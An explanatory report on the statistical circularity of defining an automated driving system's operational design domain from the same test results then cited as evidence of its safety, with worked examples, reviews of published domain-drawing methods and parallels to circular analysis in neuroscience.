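# Circularity when a driving system's own test results define its approved operating domain

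## What an operating domain is and how it comes to be approved

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while the system is engaged. Developers design nearly all such systems for limited conditions (certain roads, speeds, weather and hours of the day) and seek approval only for those conditions. These conditions are the system's operational design domain (ODD), or operating domain. The developer writes the domain down, gathers evidence that the system drives safely inside it, and submits both to a regulator.

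Suppose a developer wants to run a driverless shuttle in one town. The developer picks ten stretches of road and tests each in dry weather and in light rain, by day and by night, which makes 40 combinations. The shuttle makes 30 test runs in each, 1,200 in all. It fails at least once in 14 combinations, perhaps by braking too late for a cyclist, and never fails in the other 26. The developer defines the operating domain as those 26 combinations and tells the regulator that the shuttle has completed 780 test runs inside its domain without a failure.

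That statement is true, but the developer guaranteed the clean record by choosing the 26 combinations because they had no failures. A regulator who accepts the 780 passes as proof of safety counts the same results twice, first as the reason for the boundary and then as evidence that the system is safe inside it.

### What the standards define

The usual definitions come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021). SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), and reserves the term ADS for levels 3 to 5, where the system does all the steering, braking and watching of the road. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. At level 4, the system must bring itself to a safe state when something goes wrong. A level 5 system has no limits on its operating conditions, so it has no domain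 to define. SAE defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function", including limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. One of its examples is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

For writing such a domain down, there is ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), number 34503. ISO groups the conditions under scenery (roads, junctions, signs), environment (weather, light, connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself), and asks developers to state limits that someone can measure. A short ODD, put together mostly from illustrations in the two standards, might read:

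> Motorways only. Up to 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in rain. Rain below 2.5 mm per hour. Daylight only.

This specification does not mention fog. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) describes a permissive assumption, under which any condition the specification omits is allowed at every value. Fog of any density would then be inside this domain. Under a related ISO rule, a developer who names a broad attribute includes all its predefined subattributes, listed or not. Hawkins warns in *Defining the operating environment*, University of York guidance for automotive engineers, that developers may never consider an omitted condition when they assess safety, and that unexpected hazards can follow.

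Shakeri also complains that SAE never defines "operating condition" or "restriction", but for the present problem it matters more whether the ODD describes what the designers intended or what the system can do. SAE's wording concerns intent. ISO's introduction describes the ODD as the conditions within which an ADS *can* drive safely, although a later clause returns to the conditions for which its makers designed it. The choice affects what a failed test means. If the domain is a statement of intent, a failure inside it shows that the system is inadequate. But if the domain is defined as the conditions in which the system drives safely, a failure shows only that the boundary is in the wrong place, and every system, good or bad, is "safe inside its domain". Neither standards body draws that conclusion, but the wording allows it.

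A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on a draft United Nations rule, says manufacturers use the safety case to show that they have identified and reduced the hazards and validated the system for its intended scope. A UN forum adopted global rules in June 2026 that require manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). ISO calls the ODD definition an essential contribution to the safety case. Hawkins lists three things the developer then has to show. The first, which the circularity concerns, is that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions. The others are that it detects when those conditions no longer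 hold and that it reaches a safe state when they do not.

### Which comes first, the domain or the tests

In the textbook order, the developer states the domain before testing the system. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) treats the operational design domain (ODD) as the boundaries within which the system has to work, and its first requirement for the tests is that they cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. ISO describes a procedure that follows the same order. Engineers analyze the designed ODD to create test scenarios, choose behaviors to test from a library, and check how much of the ODD the scenarios cover. They also test across the boundary and beyond it, for instance to check that the system does not engage where it should not drive. A failure inside the domain is then hard to explain away, because the developer had already said that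 the system would work there.

Practice may be less tidy. The patent *System, device and method of identifying and updating the operational design domain* gives an unflattering account of the usual method, in which a company picks an area for business reasons, maps it, runs some basic tests in simulation or on a closed course, and sends cars out with safety drivers. When road testing ends, the company claims the whole area as the ODD, however often the drivers had to intervene. The patent cites safety reports from GM, Ford and Waymo, but people seeking a patent have an interest in making existing methods look poor, so its reading of those reports deserves some caution. The complaint is still fair in principle, because stating a domain in advance achieves little if failures don't change it. The patent proposes evaluating the system first, over a proposed map and range of weather, and basing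 the ODD on the part where the risk stays under a threshold.

There are other reasons to start from data. Experts traditionally write the ODD early in a project, but Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, point out that the dependencies between conditions are often almost impossible to define beforehand, especially when weather is involved. They construct the ODD afterwards, from data already collected. Their real-world case is from aviation, and their data record which conditions belong to the domain rather than which tests a system passed, so their method is not in itself circular. It would become circular if a driving developer used test passes and failures as the labels.

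Defining the domain from test results can reveal conditions that an engineer might not think to exclude. Hawkins mentions, for example, that cameras work poorly in bright sunlight at oblique angles. The drawback is that a failure then moves the domain's boundary instead of counting against the system.

Real projects mix the two orders, and the published guidance allows for this. ISO lets the manufacturer decide where to place the boundary and says that defining the ODD may be iterative, with conditions gradually added or removed during development. Hawkins recommends starting with a coarse definition and refining it, partly from operating experience, and says that further restrictions may be needed if a developer cannot demonstrate sufficient safety within the defined conditions.

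This is sound engineering advice. A vehicle that cannot cope with ice should stay off it, and a developer who shrinks the domain after bad results is behaving better than one who refuses. But the remaining domain still needs evidence, and Hawkins does not say whether the tests that prompted a restriction may also serve as that evidence. ISO expressly excludes basic test procedures from its standard's scope. An MIT thesis, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) framework for driver-automation integrated systems* (2020), found no clear standard or systematic process for evaluating a system to determine its ODD. ISO's standard came three years later, but it mainly standardizes how to describe a domain.

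The shuttle developer could therefore truthfully say that it first stated a domain of all 40 combinations, then restricted it when it could not show that the shuttle was safe in 14 of them. Nothing in the York guidance forbids this, and on paper it looks like the standard order followed by a prudent correction.

### Cutting the domain into cells

A cell is one combination of conditions, such as one road segment in light rain at night, that a developer tests and then includes or excludes. The shuttle's 40 combinations are therefore 40 cells. The closest concept in the engineering literature is the "micro-ODD", or µODD. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) proposes dividing an ODD into many such regions, each with bounded conditions and matched to a concrete validation test.

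The operating domain is divided into regions so that each can have its own worst case. In a worked example with two cars traveling at 25 meters per second, the safe gap between them is 1.4 meters if the front car can brake only weakly and the rear car brakes very well. It is 727 meters if the rear car is on ice and the front car has good grip. A single worst case for the whole domain would require the larger gap even on a dry summer road, where nobody could enforce it.

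In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) applied µODDs to a locomotive. They simulated a shunting yard in Munich, broke one maneuver into four µODDs and ran 56 tests, with cubes of up to 3 meters as obstacles. In one scenario, with the cube on the locomotive's own track, the system handled every cube smaller than 2 meters and failed at 2 meters and above. They treated the failures as a fault to repair and named the software settings to adjust.

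A developer could instead have redrawn the boundary so that the domain covered only obstacles under 2 meters. Every remaining test in that scenario would then be a pass, but any assessor would notice that a domain for a freight yard excluded anything the size of a freight wagon. Excluding "segment 7, light rain, night" looks much more reasonable. The assessor would have little evidence for judging whether the system is really worse in that cell than in the ones the developer kept, or whether it had one unlucky run there and some lucky ones elsewhere.

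### What a clean record can support

The true failure rate is the rate at which the system would fail over unlimited fresh tests of the same conditions. Nobody can observe it directly. The developer instead has the apparent failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of tests, counted on the same tests used to choose the domain. For the shuttle, this is 0 out of 780.

When a domain has several cells, both rates depend on the test distribution, which is how often each condition occurs in the tests. The shuttle made 30 runs in every cell, so a wet night counts as much as a dry afternoon. Passengers would probably encounter a different mix of conditions.

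An observed rate of zero does not mean the true rate is zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) made this point to surgeons who were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. It recommended a simple formula, now known as the rule of three, for the largest risk compatible with such a record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) traces the formula to papers by Louis in 1981 and by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. Applying it to driving tests, as this report does, is an inference from that medical work.

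The formula gives an upper confidence bound, a value that a valid procedure places above the true failure rate with a stated frequency, here 95%. The derivation takes a few lines. Let the true failure rate be *p*, and let the developer run *n* independent tests. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now find the value of *p* at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty event:

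(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, and therefore

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true rate were any higher than this, *n* tests without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. The approximation is good even for a modest number of tests. For 30 tests, the exact bound is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%. For 300 tests, the figures are 0.99% and 1%. Eypasch and colleagues advise using the rule only for more than 30 tests.

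A single shuttle cell with 30 clean runs is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of nearly one in ten. The developer will prefer to pool the 26 cells, because with 780 clean runs the rule gives 3/780, or about 0.38%, which looks far better in a safety case.

The developer may quote that figure only if the tests were independent and someone fixed the tested population before seeing the results. Thirty replays of one simulated scene do not count as 30 independent tests. The population has to be fixed first because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the probability that a population named in advance passes all *n* tests. If the developer had named those 26 cells at the outset and run the same 780 tests, 0.38% would be a valid 95% bound on their average failure rate, with each cell counting equally.

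The developer named the 26 cells afterwards and chose them because they had no failures. Cells picked this way show a clean record with probability 1, whatever *p* is, rather than (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is selection bias, the error that arises when data are reported because they looked good. The derivation relies on a 5% probability of a clean record, which no longer applies. The 26 cells may well be safe, but the developer cannot get the 0.38% figure from these 780 runs.

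## Procedures that draw the domain from test results

Keeping every combination of road, weather and light that had no failures, as the shuttle developer did, is about the crudest way to draw an operating domain from data. Engineers have published more careful methods, which weight failures by the harm they could cause, learn the boundary in simulation, draw it around recorded conditions, or set a separate limit for each maneuver. All of these methods use measurements to place the boundary. They differ in whether anyone then tests it with measurements not used to draw it.

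### The case for measuring first

*System, device and method of identifying and updating the operational design domain* argues for its method by criticizing the usual practice of letting business plans set the domain, mainly because that practice relies too heavily on safety drivers. Nobody tells the drivers in advance which streets or weather are risky, so they must stay fully alert everywhere, and they may not realize that the system is failing until a crash is imminent. Drivers burn out doing this work, and a software update can make what they have learned about the system unreliable. The company also has no systematic way to tell the safe parts of its area from the unsafe ones.

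A domain drawn from measured performance would help with most of this. The car could warn its driver when it was about to leave the conditions in which it performs well. The company could find dangerous combinations in recorded or simulated data before sending a car onto public roads, and would have a set procedure for revising the domain when the software changed.

Another reason to draw the domain from data is that operating conditions can depend on one another, as Christensen and colleagues at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, describe. An aircraft's landing speed, for instance, depends on weather and visibility, so a single fixed limit cannot capture it. They add that real operating conditions often have holes in them, such as particular combinations of altitude and speed that are unsafe or physically impossible. An expert who writes down separate ranges for altitude and speed will include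 these combinations, which data may reveal.

These are good reasons for letting test results draw the boundary, though not for offering the same results as proof of it.

### Scoring road segments by expected loss

The patent's own method begins with a proposed map and range of conditions, which together set the outer limit of the domain. A survey car with high-precision sensors drives the roads. The developer reduces its recordings to the quality of the production car's sensors and adds simulated variations in weather and light. For each road segment, the developer lists the kinds of object a car might meet there, with a probability for each. A building is either there or not, so its probability is normally 0 or 1, while the probabilities for pedestrians and trucks come from survey data and can change as more data arrive.

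The developer then runs the ADS on this dataset and calculates an expected loss for every segment under every combination of conditions:

risk = sum over object types of (severity × exposure × likelihood of failure)

Severity is the loss, usually in money, if the system fails to react properly to that kind of object. Exposure is how often the object turns up on the segment. The likelihood of failure comes from the system's performance on the dataset. Combinations with a total below a preset threshold go into the domain. In the inventors' example, one block of a city street qualifies in clear, cloudy and lightly rainy weather, while a stretch of highway qualifies only in clear or cloudy weather.

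This is a clear improvement on counting failures because the formula treats missing a traffic light as more serious than missing a welcome sign. The inventors point out that an ADS known to be poor at detecting pedestrians could still qualify for divided highways, where pedestrians are rare. Approving such a system is defensible as long as the exposure figures are right.

The likelihood term is where luck comes in. Suppose, with invented figures, that failing to react to a pedestrian costs $1 million on average, that the car meets a pedestrian on 2% of trips through a segment, and that the threshold is $25 per trip. The system truly fails in one meeting out of 500. Its true risk is therefore

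$1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.002 = $40

and the segment should stay out. But 300 independent tests have a 55% chance of producing no failures at all. A developer who plugs in the observed failure fraction, zero, gets a risk of $0 from pedestrians, however severe a collision would be, and the segment goes in. With the rule of three, the developer would instead use 3/300, or 1%, calculate a risk of $200, and leave the segment out.

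The inventors' flowchart has no step that would catch this mistake. It goes directly from the comparison with the threshold to the finished domain, and the inventors describe the procedure as proving that the domain has bounded risk before road testing begins. The only evidence for the segments' risk is the evaluation that selected them. Later road tests could in principle supply fresh evidence, but the flowchart feeds new performance data back into the evaluation, which combines them with the old data to redraw the domain.

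Business reasons can still affect the domain. The inventors let a company base severity values on business strategy as well as on records such as insurance payouts, and they list a new risk threshold among the inputs that can trigger an update. A company could therefore enlarge its domain by accepting more risk, without the car driving any better.

### Learning the boundary in simulation

Hazem Torfah and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, developed a method that turns the domain into a runtime monitor, a program that tracks the vehicle while it drives and raises an alarm when it predicts trouble. Cluitmans's (2025) bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, restates the method and applies a variation to simulated cars.

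The designers first write a specification, for example that the car must not hit a parked vehicle, and choose a prediction horizon of *d* time steps. A sequence of observations belongs to the domain only if every possible continuation over the next *d* steps still meets the specification, whatever the system was really doing when it produced those observations. The domain therefore describes what the system can do rather than what its designers intended, and by definition the system cannot violate the specification within *d* steps of a point inside it. The monitor can still misjudge where the domain lies, because nobody can list every sequence that a real system might produce.

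The procedure for learning the monitor runs in a loop:

1. The developer describes a driving situation in Scenic, a programming language for scenes with random elements, and simulates many runs.
2. The developer labels the observed sequences according to whether a violation followed, and trains a classifier on them. Cluitmans uses a decision tree, which is easy for people to inspect.
3. The developer tries the monitor on further simulated runs and collects its mistakes, known as counterexamples. Some are missed alarms, where a violation follows and the monitor gave no warning. Others are false alarms.
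4. The counterexamples join the training data, and the developer trains the monitor again.

This kind of refinement is called "counterexample-guided", and the Berkeley group combines it with conformance testing, which compares the monitor's predictions with what the simulated system then does. The test samples situations that the scenario program can generate, in the proportions set by its random choices. If the last round uses new runs and nobody changes the monitor afterwards, that round's error rate is a fair estimate for the simulated population. If the round leads to another revision, its runs become training data. Either way, the test cannot reveal a problem with something the scenario's writer left out, such as a cyclist or a wet road. Cluitmans notes that the definition of a monitor does not guarantee its accuracy, and that a perfect one would require seeing every possible sequence.

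In the thesis, Cluitmans tests the method in three scenarios with only two cars, one driving and one parked. The driving car brakes when the monitor raises an alarm. Cluitmans measures both how many runs end in a violation and how many trigger an alarm, because a monitor that always raised the alarm would prevent every collision but also keep the car from driving. Decision trees did well in the simple scenarios, with very few violations and a stable alarm rate. As the scenarios became more complex, the trees tended to overfit to quirks of the training runs and raised alarms far more often than the violation rate could justify. Excess alarms err on the safe side, but a real street is much more complicated than any of these scenarios.

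### Enclosing recorded conditions

The DLR researchers start from records of operation. Each record is a point whose coordinates are the measured conditions at one moment, such as altitude and speed, and someone has already labeled it as belonging to the domain. The researchers set some of these records aside, merge near-duplicates among the rest, and center a kernel on each one that remains. A kernel is a smooth bump that equals 1 at the record itself and falls toward 0 with distance. Kernels are wide where records are dense and narrow where a record is isolated. For any new condition *x*, the *N* kernels combine into a single affinity score:

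α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α_N(*x*))

If two kernels each contribute 0.6 and the others almost nothing, the affinity is about 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.84. When the developer also has examples of conditions outside the domain, the procedure narrows the most influential kernels until the affinity at every such point is below a chosen cap. The domain is then every condition with an affinity above a threshold.

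The developer sets the threshold using the records set aside at the start. Suppose there are 99 records and the developer is willing to exclude 10% of good conditions by mistake. The developer ranks the records by affinity and puts the threshold at the tenth lowest. Another good record from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the enlarged ranking, so its chance of falling below the threshold is at most 10%. This bound holds whatever the shape of the domain.

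This procedure separates drawing the boundary from checking it, but only for one kind of error. Every held-out record shows a condition that belongs inside, so these records can show how often the boundary wrongly excludes good conditions but not how often it includes unsafe ones. The researchers state that the guarantee covers only false exclusion. To limit false inclusion, they rely on a mathematical analysis of how far the region spreads beyond the data, and on the outside examples. The guarantee therefore covers the error that matters less to a regulator, because excluding a good street loses the operator some business, while including a bad one can injure someone.

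Their aviation test used data for two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one that changes altitude and one that turns. The first had 622,110 recorded states and the second 385,925. The researchers built a region from each set and compared it with a domain already known from earlier work at a million sample points. At every threshold, more than 99% of the points that the method placed inside belonged to the known domain. If the method had accepted every point, those shares would have been 79% and 74%. With the threshold set for 10% false exclusion, however, the regions contained only 59% and 46% of the sample points that belonged inside.

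Those results can differ from 10% because the guarantee applies only to new records that resemble the old ones, and the recorded flights had never covered large parts of the known domain. So even the error that the held-out data do control stays within its limit only while conditions occur in the same proportions as in the old records.

In another experiment, the researchers removed a dangerous region from the altitude data, where aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and no more than eight seconds from their closest approach. They then measured the share of held-out points from that region that each boundary wrongly included. The simplest method, which draws a tight boundary around all the records, included 54.7% of them. The kernels included 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% when the researchers supplied points from the region as examples of outside conditions. Part of the improvement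 therefore depended on someone having already labeled those conditions as outside. The researchers warn that the adjustment works only where such examples exist, and that unsafe regions missing from the examples may remain inside the boundary.

They also acknowledge a larger limitation. Their domain shows where operating data are dense, not where operation is safe, so an unsafe condition that appears in the records stays inside the domain. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the domain converges on the true region as records accumulate, but "true" here means the region the records come from. They did not evaluate the effect of mislabeled records or of operating conditions that drift from those in development. They describe the result as one piece of evidence within a broader safety case.

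If the developer of a driving system adopted the method with test passes as its labels, the main worry would be mislabeled records. This is an inference, since nobody at DLR proposes using the method this way. A lucky pass would become a record like any other, and its kernel would extend the domain into neighboring conditions that no one had tested. The held-out records would also be passes, so they would show that the boundary seldom rejects a condition in which the car passed a test, which is weak evidence that the car is safe there.

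### Setting a noise limit for each maneuver

In *When and How Severely*, NVIDIA researchers Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) applied the idea to a newer kind of driving software. Alpamayo R1 is an openly available 10-billion-parameter model that turns camera images into a planned path and a short written explanation, for instance that the car is slowing because the vehicle ahead is braking. They measured how much image noise the model tolerates and derived a separate limit for each maneuver.

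The test used 1,996 real driving clips and eight degraded versions of each: four with random noise (at strengths 10, 30, 50 and 70), one darker, one brighter and two with added fog. For each of the resulting 15,968 pairs of clip and disturbance, the error is the average distance between the model's planned path and the recorded path. A maneuver's noise limit is the highest tested strength at which the error, averaged over that maneuver's clips, stays less than 15% above the error on clean images. For all the clips together, the limit is 50.

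The results by maneuver show why the researchers object to a single figure. The last column relates to the severity of failures.

| Maneuver | Clips | Noise limit | 95% interval | High-severity share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging right | 7 | 30 | 30–70 | 13.6% |
| Lane keeping | 213 | 50 | 10–70 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 30–70 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 30–70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 50–70 | 6.8% |
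| Stop signals | 302 | 70 | 50–70 | 11.8% |
| Intersections | 344 | 70 | 50–70 | 8.8% |

A uniform limit of 50 would be stricter than necessary for four of the maneuvers and possibly too loose for nudging around a parked car. Intersections are the most complex scenes in the set, yet the model tolerated more noise there than when following a vehicle. The researchers' explanation is that traffic lights and crossing traffic stand out enough to be detected despite the noise, while following a vehicle needs a continuous estimate of distance. If they are right, someone relying on intuition would have wrongly set a stricter limit for intersections than for following a vehicle, which supports the patent's case for measuring first.

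The researchers also measured the severity of failures, which noise limits do not capture. When a disturbance changed the model's written explanation, the planned path moved about five times as far as when the explanation stayed the same. The researchers sorted the 5,443 cases with changed explanations into six bands by how far the path moved, and counted the top two as high-severity. Stop signals have one of the loosest noise limits but one of the largest shares of severe failures, presumably because a mistake there means going instead of stopping. The researchers had no data on collisions, so these bands are only a proxy for harm.

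Many of the limits depend on small differences. When the researchers recalculated the overall limit on the 1,558 clips with a named maneuver, it stayed at 50 because the average error at strength 70 was 2.214 meters, 5 millimeters more than the rule allowed. They also used bootstrapping, recalculating each limit on 10,000 random redraws of the clips, with repeats allowed. The limit for stop signals reached 70 in 56.2% of the redraws and the limit for intersections did so in 58.0%, which the researchers call suggestive but not definitive.

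Right turns are the most revealing case. With only 40 clips, the error was lower on noisy images than on clean ones, which the researchers attribute to the small sample. Right turns nevertheless receive the loosest limit available, and the bootstrap makes that limit look better supported than any other, since 97.5% of the redraws reached 70. Only new right turns could expose the problem, because every redraw uses the same 40 clips and inherits whatever is odd about them. The rule also allows more extra error on maneuvers the model already handles badly. The model's clean error is highest on right turns, at 3.11 meters, so a 15% allowance permits 47 centimeters of extra error there, compared with 20 centimeters for lane keeping, where the model does best.

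The researchers then outline how these numbers could support a decision to release the software under ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. A maneuver would pass if the noise stays within that maneuver's limit and the share of severe failures stays under a ceiling. The first item of evidence is the table of limits, which comes from the same clips used to set them. The model is certain to meet the error target at each limit on those clips, because each limit is defined as a noise strength at which it did so. The severity condition is less circular, because the researchers leave it to others to set the ceiling by judging what risk is acceptable, and a maneuver could fail it. However, the shares of severe failures that would be compared with the ceiling also come from the same clips.

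The researchers call their analysis exploratory and say it is not a compliance procedure, so it would be unfair to treat it as a flawed safety case. They want at least 30 clips before anyone relies on the limit for nudging right, and they ask for a second dataset and a second model. The danger is that a developer copies the format into a real submission and leaves out the second dataset.

### Where drawing and checking are separate

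| Procedure | What draws the boundary | Separate data | What those data can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per road segment | Risk score below a threshold | None before the domain is final | Nothing |
| Monitor learned in simulation | Classifier trained on simulated runs | New simulated runs, if the monitor no longer changes | Missed and false alarms within the simulated scenarios |
| Kernels around recorded conditions | Affinity above a threshold | Held-out records of good conditions | Wrongful exclusion only |
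| Noise limit per maneuver | Error less than 15% above the clean error | None | Nothing |

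## Why selecting the regions that passed understates their risk

The shuttle developer kept the 26 combinations of conditions that had no failures and dropped the other 14. Luck alone could have produced this split. If all 40 combinations had the same true failure rate of 1.4%, each would have a 65% chance of completing 30 runs without a failure, and about 26 of the 40 would do so. Dropping the rest would then leave the shuttle's failure rate inside its domain at 1.4%, more than three times the 0.38% bound that the developer would like to quote.

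Nobody can tell from the shuttle's results whether this happened. The size of the error is easier to see in invented cases where the true rates are known.

### A thousand identical cells

In Example A, a developer divides the proposed domain into 1,000 cells and runs 20 independent tests in each. The true failure rate is 5% in every cell. A cell passes all its tests with probability

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.358

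so about 358 cells finish with a clean record. The developer draws the boundary around them and reports 358 × 20 = 7,160 tests without a failure. The rule of three turns this into an upper bound of 3/7,160, or 0.042%. But the cells were all alike, so the true failure rate inside the domain is still 5%, and the bound is some 120 times too low.

The 20,000 tests produced about 1,000 failures, all in the 642 cells that the developer left out. The apparent failure rate is therefore 0% inside the boundary and 7.8% outside it, although the two regions do not differ. In a second round of tests, both rates would be near 5%. A developer who had updated the software between rounds might well credit the update with the improvement in the excluded cells. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a similar error in neuroscience, where researchers find no overall effect, sort neurons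 by their initial activity, and then find that the less active ones have become more active.

The general calculation allows each cell *i* to have its own true failure rate *pᵢ*. With *n* tests per cell, the expected number of cells that pass is the sum of (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ, and the true failure rate in the resulting domain is approximately

sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ ÷ sum of (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ

The apparent failure rate in the approved domain is zero, whatever the true failure probabilities *pᵢ* of its regions. The selection bias is the difference between this apparent rate and the domain's true failure rate.

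### A domain that selection improves

Example A is an extreme case because no cell was better than any other. In Example B, 900 of the 1,000 cells have a true failure rate of 0.1% and the other 100 have a rate of 10%. The developer again runs 20 tests in each cell and keeps the cells with no failures. About 882 good cells and 12 bad ones pass.

Here selection removes 88 of the 100 bad cells, along with 18 good ones, and lowers the true failure rate from 1.09% to 0.235%. The 12 remaining bad cells make up little more than 1% of the domain but cause 58% of its failures. But the developer has about 17,880 clean tests, which give a naive upper bound of 0.017%, about one-fourteenth of the true rate.

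Running more tests before choosing does not solve the problem. With 100 tests per cell, practically no bad cell gets through, and the true rate falls to 0.1%. But about 86 good cells now drop out after an unlucky failure or two, and every recorded failure leaves the domain with them. The naive bound falls even faster than the true rate:

| | Example A, 20 tests per cell | Example B, 20 tests per cell | Example B, 100 tests per cell |
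|---|---|---|---|
| True failure rate, all cells | 5% | 1.09% | 1.09% |
| Cells kept | 358 | 894 | 814 |
| True failure rate, cells kept | 5% | 0.235% | 0.1% |
| Naive upper bound | 0.042% | 0.017% | 0.0037% |
| Bound too low by a factor of | 120 | 14 | 27 |

In the last column, the domain is safer, but the developer's claim about it is less accurate. The tests were worth running, but the developer used them to choose the cells and cannot also use the clean record to certify that choice. Both examples also assume, in the developer's favor, that the tests reached every condition in the domain.

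### Circular analysis in other fields

Neuroscientists argued publicly about this error in 2009. A brain scanner measures activity in up to 100,000 small cubes, called voxels, and researchers usually pick out the interesting ones for closer study. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues objected to "double dipping", which means using the same data both to pick voxels and to measure the effect in them. Measurements mix real effects with noise, so the selection favors voxels where noise happened to make the effect look larger.

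The researchers demonstrated this on scans of people who looked at pictures and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the scanning runs to pick voxels that responded differently between conditions, then trained a simple classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier appeared to identify both the type of object and the judgment with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The same analysis gave equivalent results on random numbers. When the researchers picked the voxels using separate data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, it fell to about 75% for the type of object and to chance for the judgment.

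The classifier's training and test runs were separate, but the voxels had already been chosen using both. A driving-system developer could make the same mistake by choosing cells with no failures in all 20 runs, then setting 10 of those runs aside as "validation". Those 10 runs would show no failures in the approved domain, because any cell with a failure would already have been excluded.

Another of their simulations is closer to Example B. A block of 100 voxels responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. The researchers picked voxels by how much more they responded to A than to D, using a properly strict threshold. This selection found the right region, with a few mistakes around its edge, but still biased the measurements inside it. A appeared stronger than B at the 5% significance level in 20 of 100 simulations, when a correct test would give about five.

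Kriegeskorte and colleagues reviewed 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 papers and could not tell whether another 20 contained one. They did not conclude that all 57 were wrong, since the distortions might be small or might not affect the main claim. Their paper called circularity "the error that beautifies results". Better-looking results appeal to authors and editors, and a company seeking approval for a vehicle has at least as strong a reason to welcome them.

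In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues agreed about the mechanism but not about the harm. Lindquist thought reporting inflated effects was less serious if the aim was only to detect which regions had some effect. Vul thought such estimates were meaningless for inference because nobody knows how inflated they are. This disagreement matters less for driving. A developer who only wants to find promising cells can choose them by their clean records, but a safety case requires an estimate of how often the vehicle fails.

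Statisticians now treat the problem as part of selective inference, the study of how to draw conclusions about questions chosen by looking at the same data. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated an analyst who picks the candidate with the highest score and calculates an ordinary 90% interval for its true value. The interval contained the true value less than 1% of the time when the candidates did not really differ, 78% of the time when they differed moderately, and 89% of the time when they differed greatly. When the differences are large, the best candidate almost always scores highest, so luck has little effect on which one is picked.

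A zero-failure rule understates risk even when the good cells differ clearly from the bad ones, because it still discards every failure that a good cell happens to have. Benjamini and Meir (2018), in *Selective correlations*, point out that a stricter threshold lets only extreme values through, so the estimates remain biased even when false discoveries are perfectly controlled. Example B is consistent with this, since its bound went from 14 to 27 times too low as the entry requirement rose from 20 clean tests to 100. None of these statisticians discusses operating domains, so the connection to driving is an inference, but the arithmetic of the two examples does not depend on it.

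### Rubin's objection

Rubin (2024), in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, disputes that choosing a statistical result after the fact spoils it. He argues that an error rate belongs to a specific claim and isn't changed by other tests the researcher ran. Suppose a researcher tests whether men and women differ in how much they like ice cream in several European countries, and reports only the result for France. This may mislead readers about Europe, but the French test still has its usual 5% error rate. Rubin also imagines someone throwing a 20-sided die until it shows an 8, which happens on the 20th throw. That person can still truthfully say that this throw had a 5% chance of showing an 8.

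Rubin's argument is reasonable for a single driving cell. A cell with 20 clean runs has an upper bound of 13.9% on its failure rate, and tests on the other 999 cells do not change what the vehicle did there. If someone repeated the 20 runs many times, bounds calculated this way would fall below the cell's true failure rate at most 5% of the time. In both examples, 13.9% is above the true failure rate of every cell.

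The developer, however, is making a claim about the whole domain, and gets from 13.9% down to 0.042% only by pooling 358 cells. Defending that figure on Rubin's terms would require imagining a long series of repetitions in which the developer always tests those same 358 cells and reports whatever happens. In Example A, each repetition would produce about 358 failures on average, and the chance of a completely clean record would be less than 1 in 10¹⁵⁹. The error rate over that series would be below 5%, but the developer got its clean record by testing 1,000 cells and discarding the ones that failed. Similarly, the 8 on the 20th throw did have a 5% chance, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the die favors eights.

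Rubin also accepts that it is circular to use the same result to support the rationale for a hypothesis and then as additional support for the hypothesis itself, although Rubin classes this as a theoretical error, not a statistical one. The developer uses the clean runs in both ways, and the bound in Example A is 120 times too low whichever kind of error this is.

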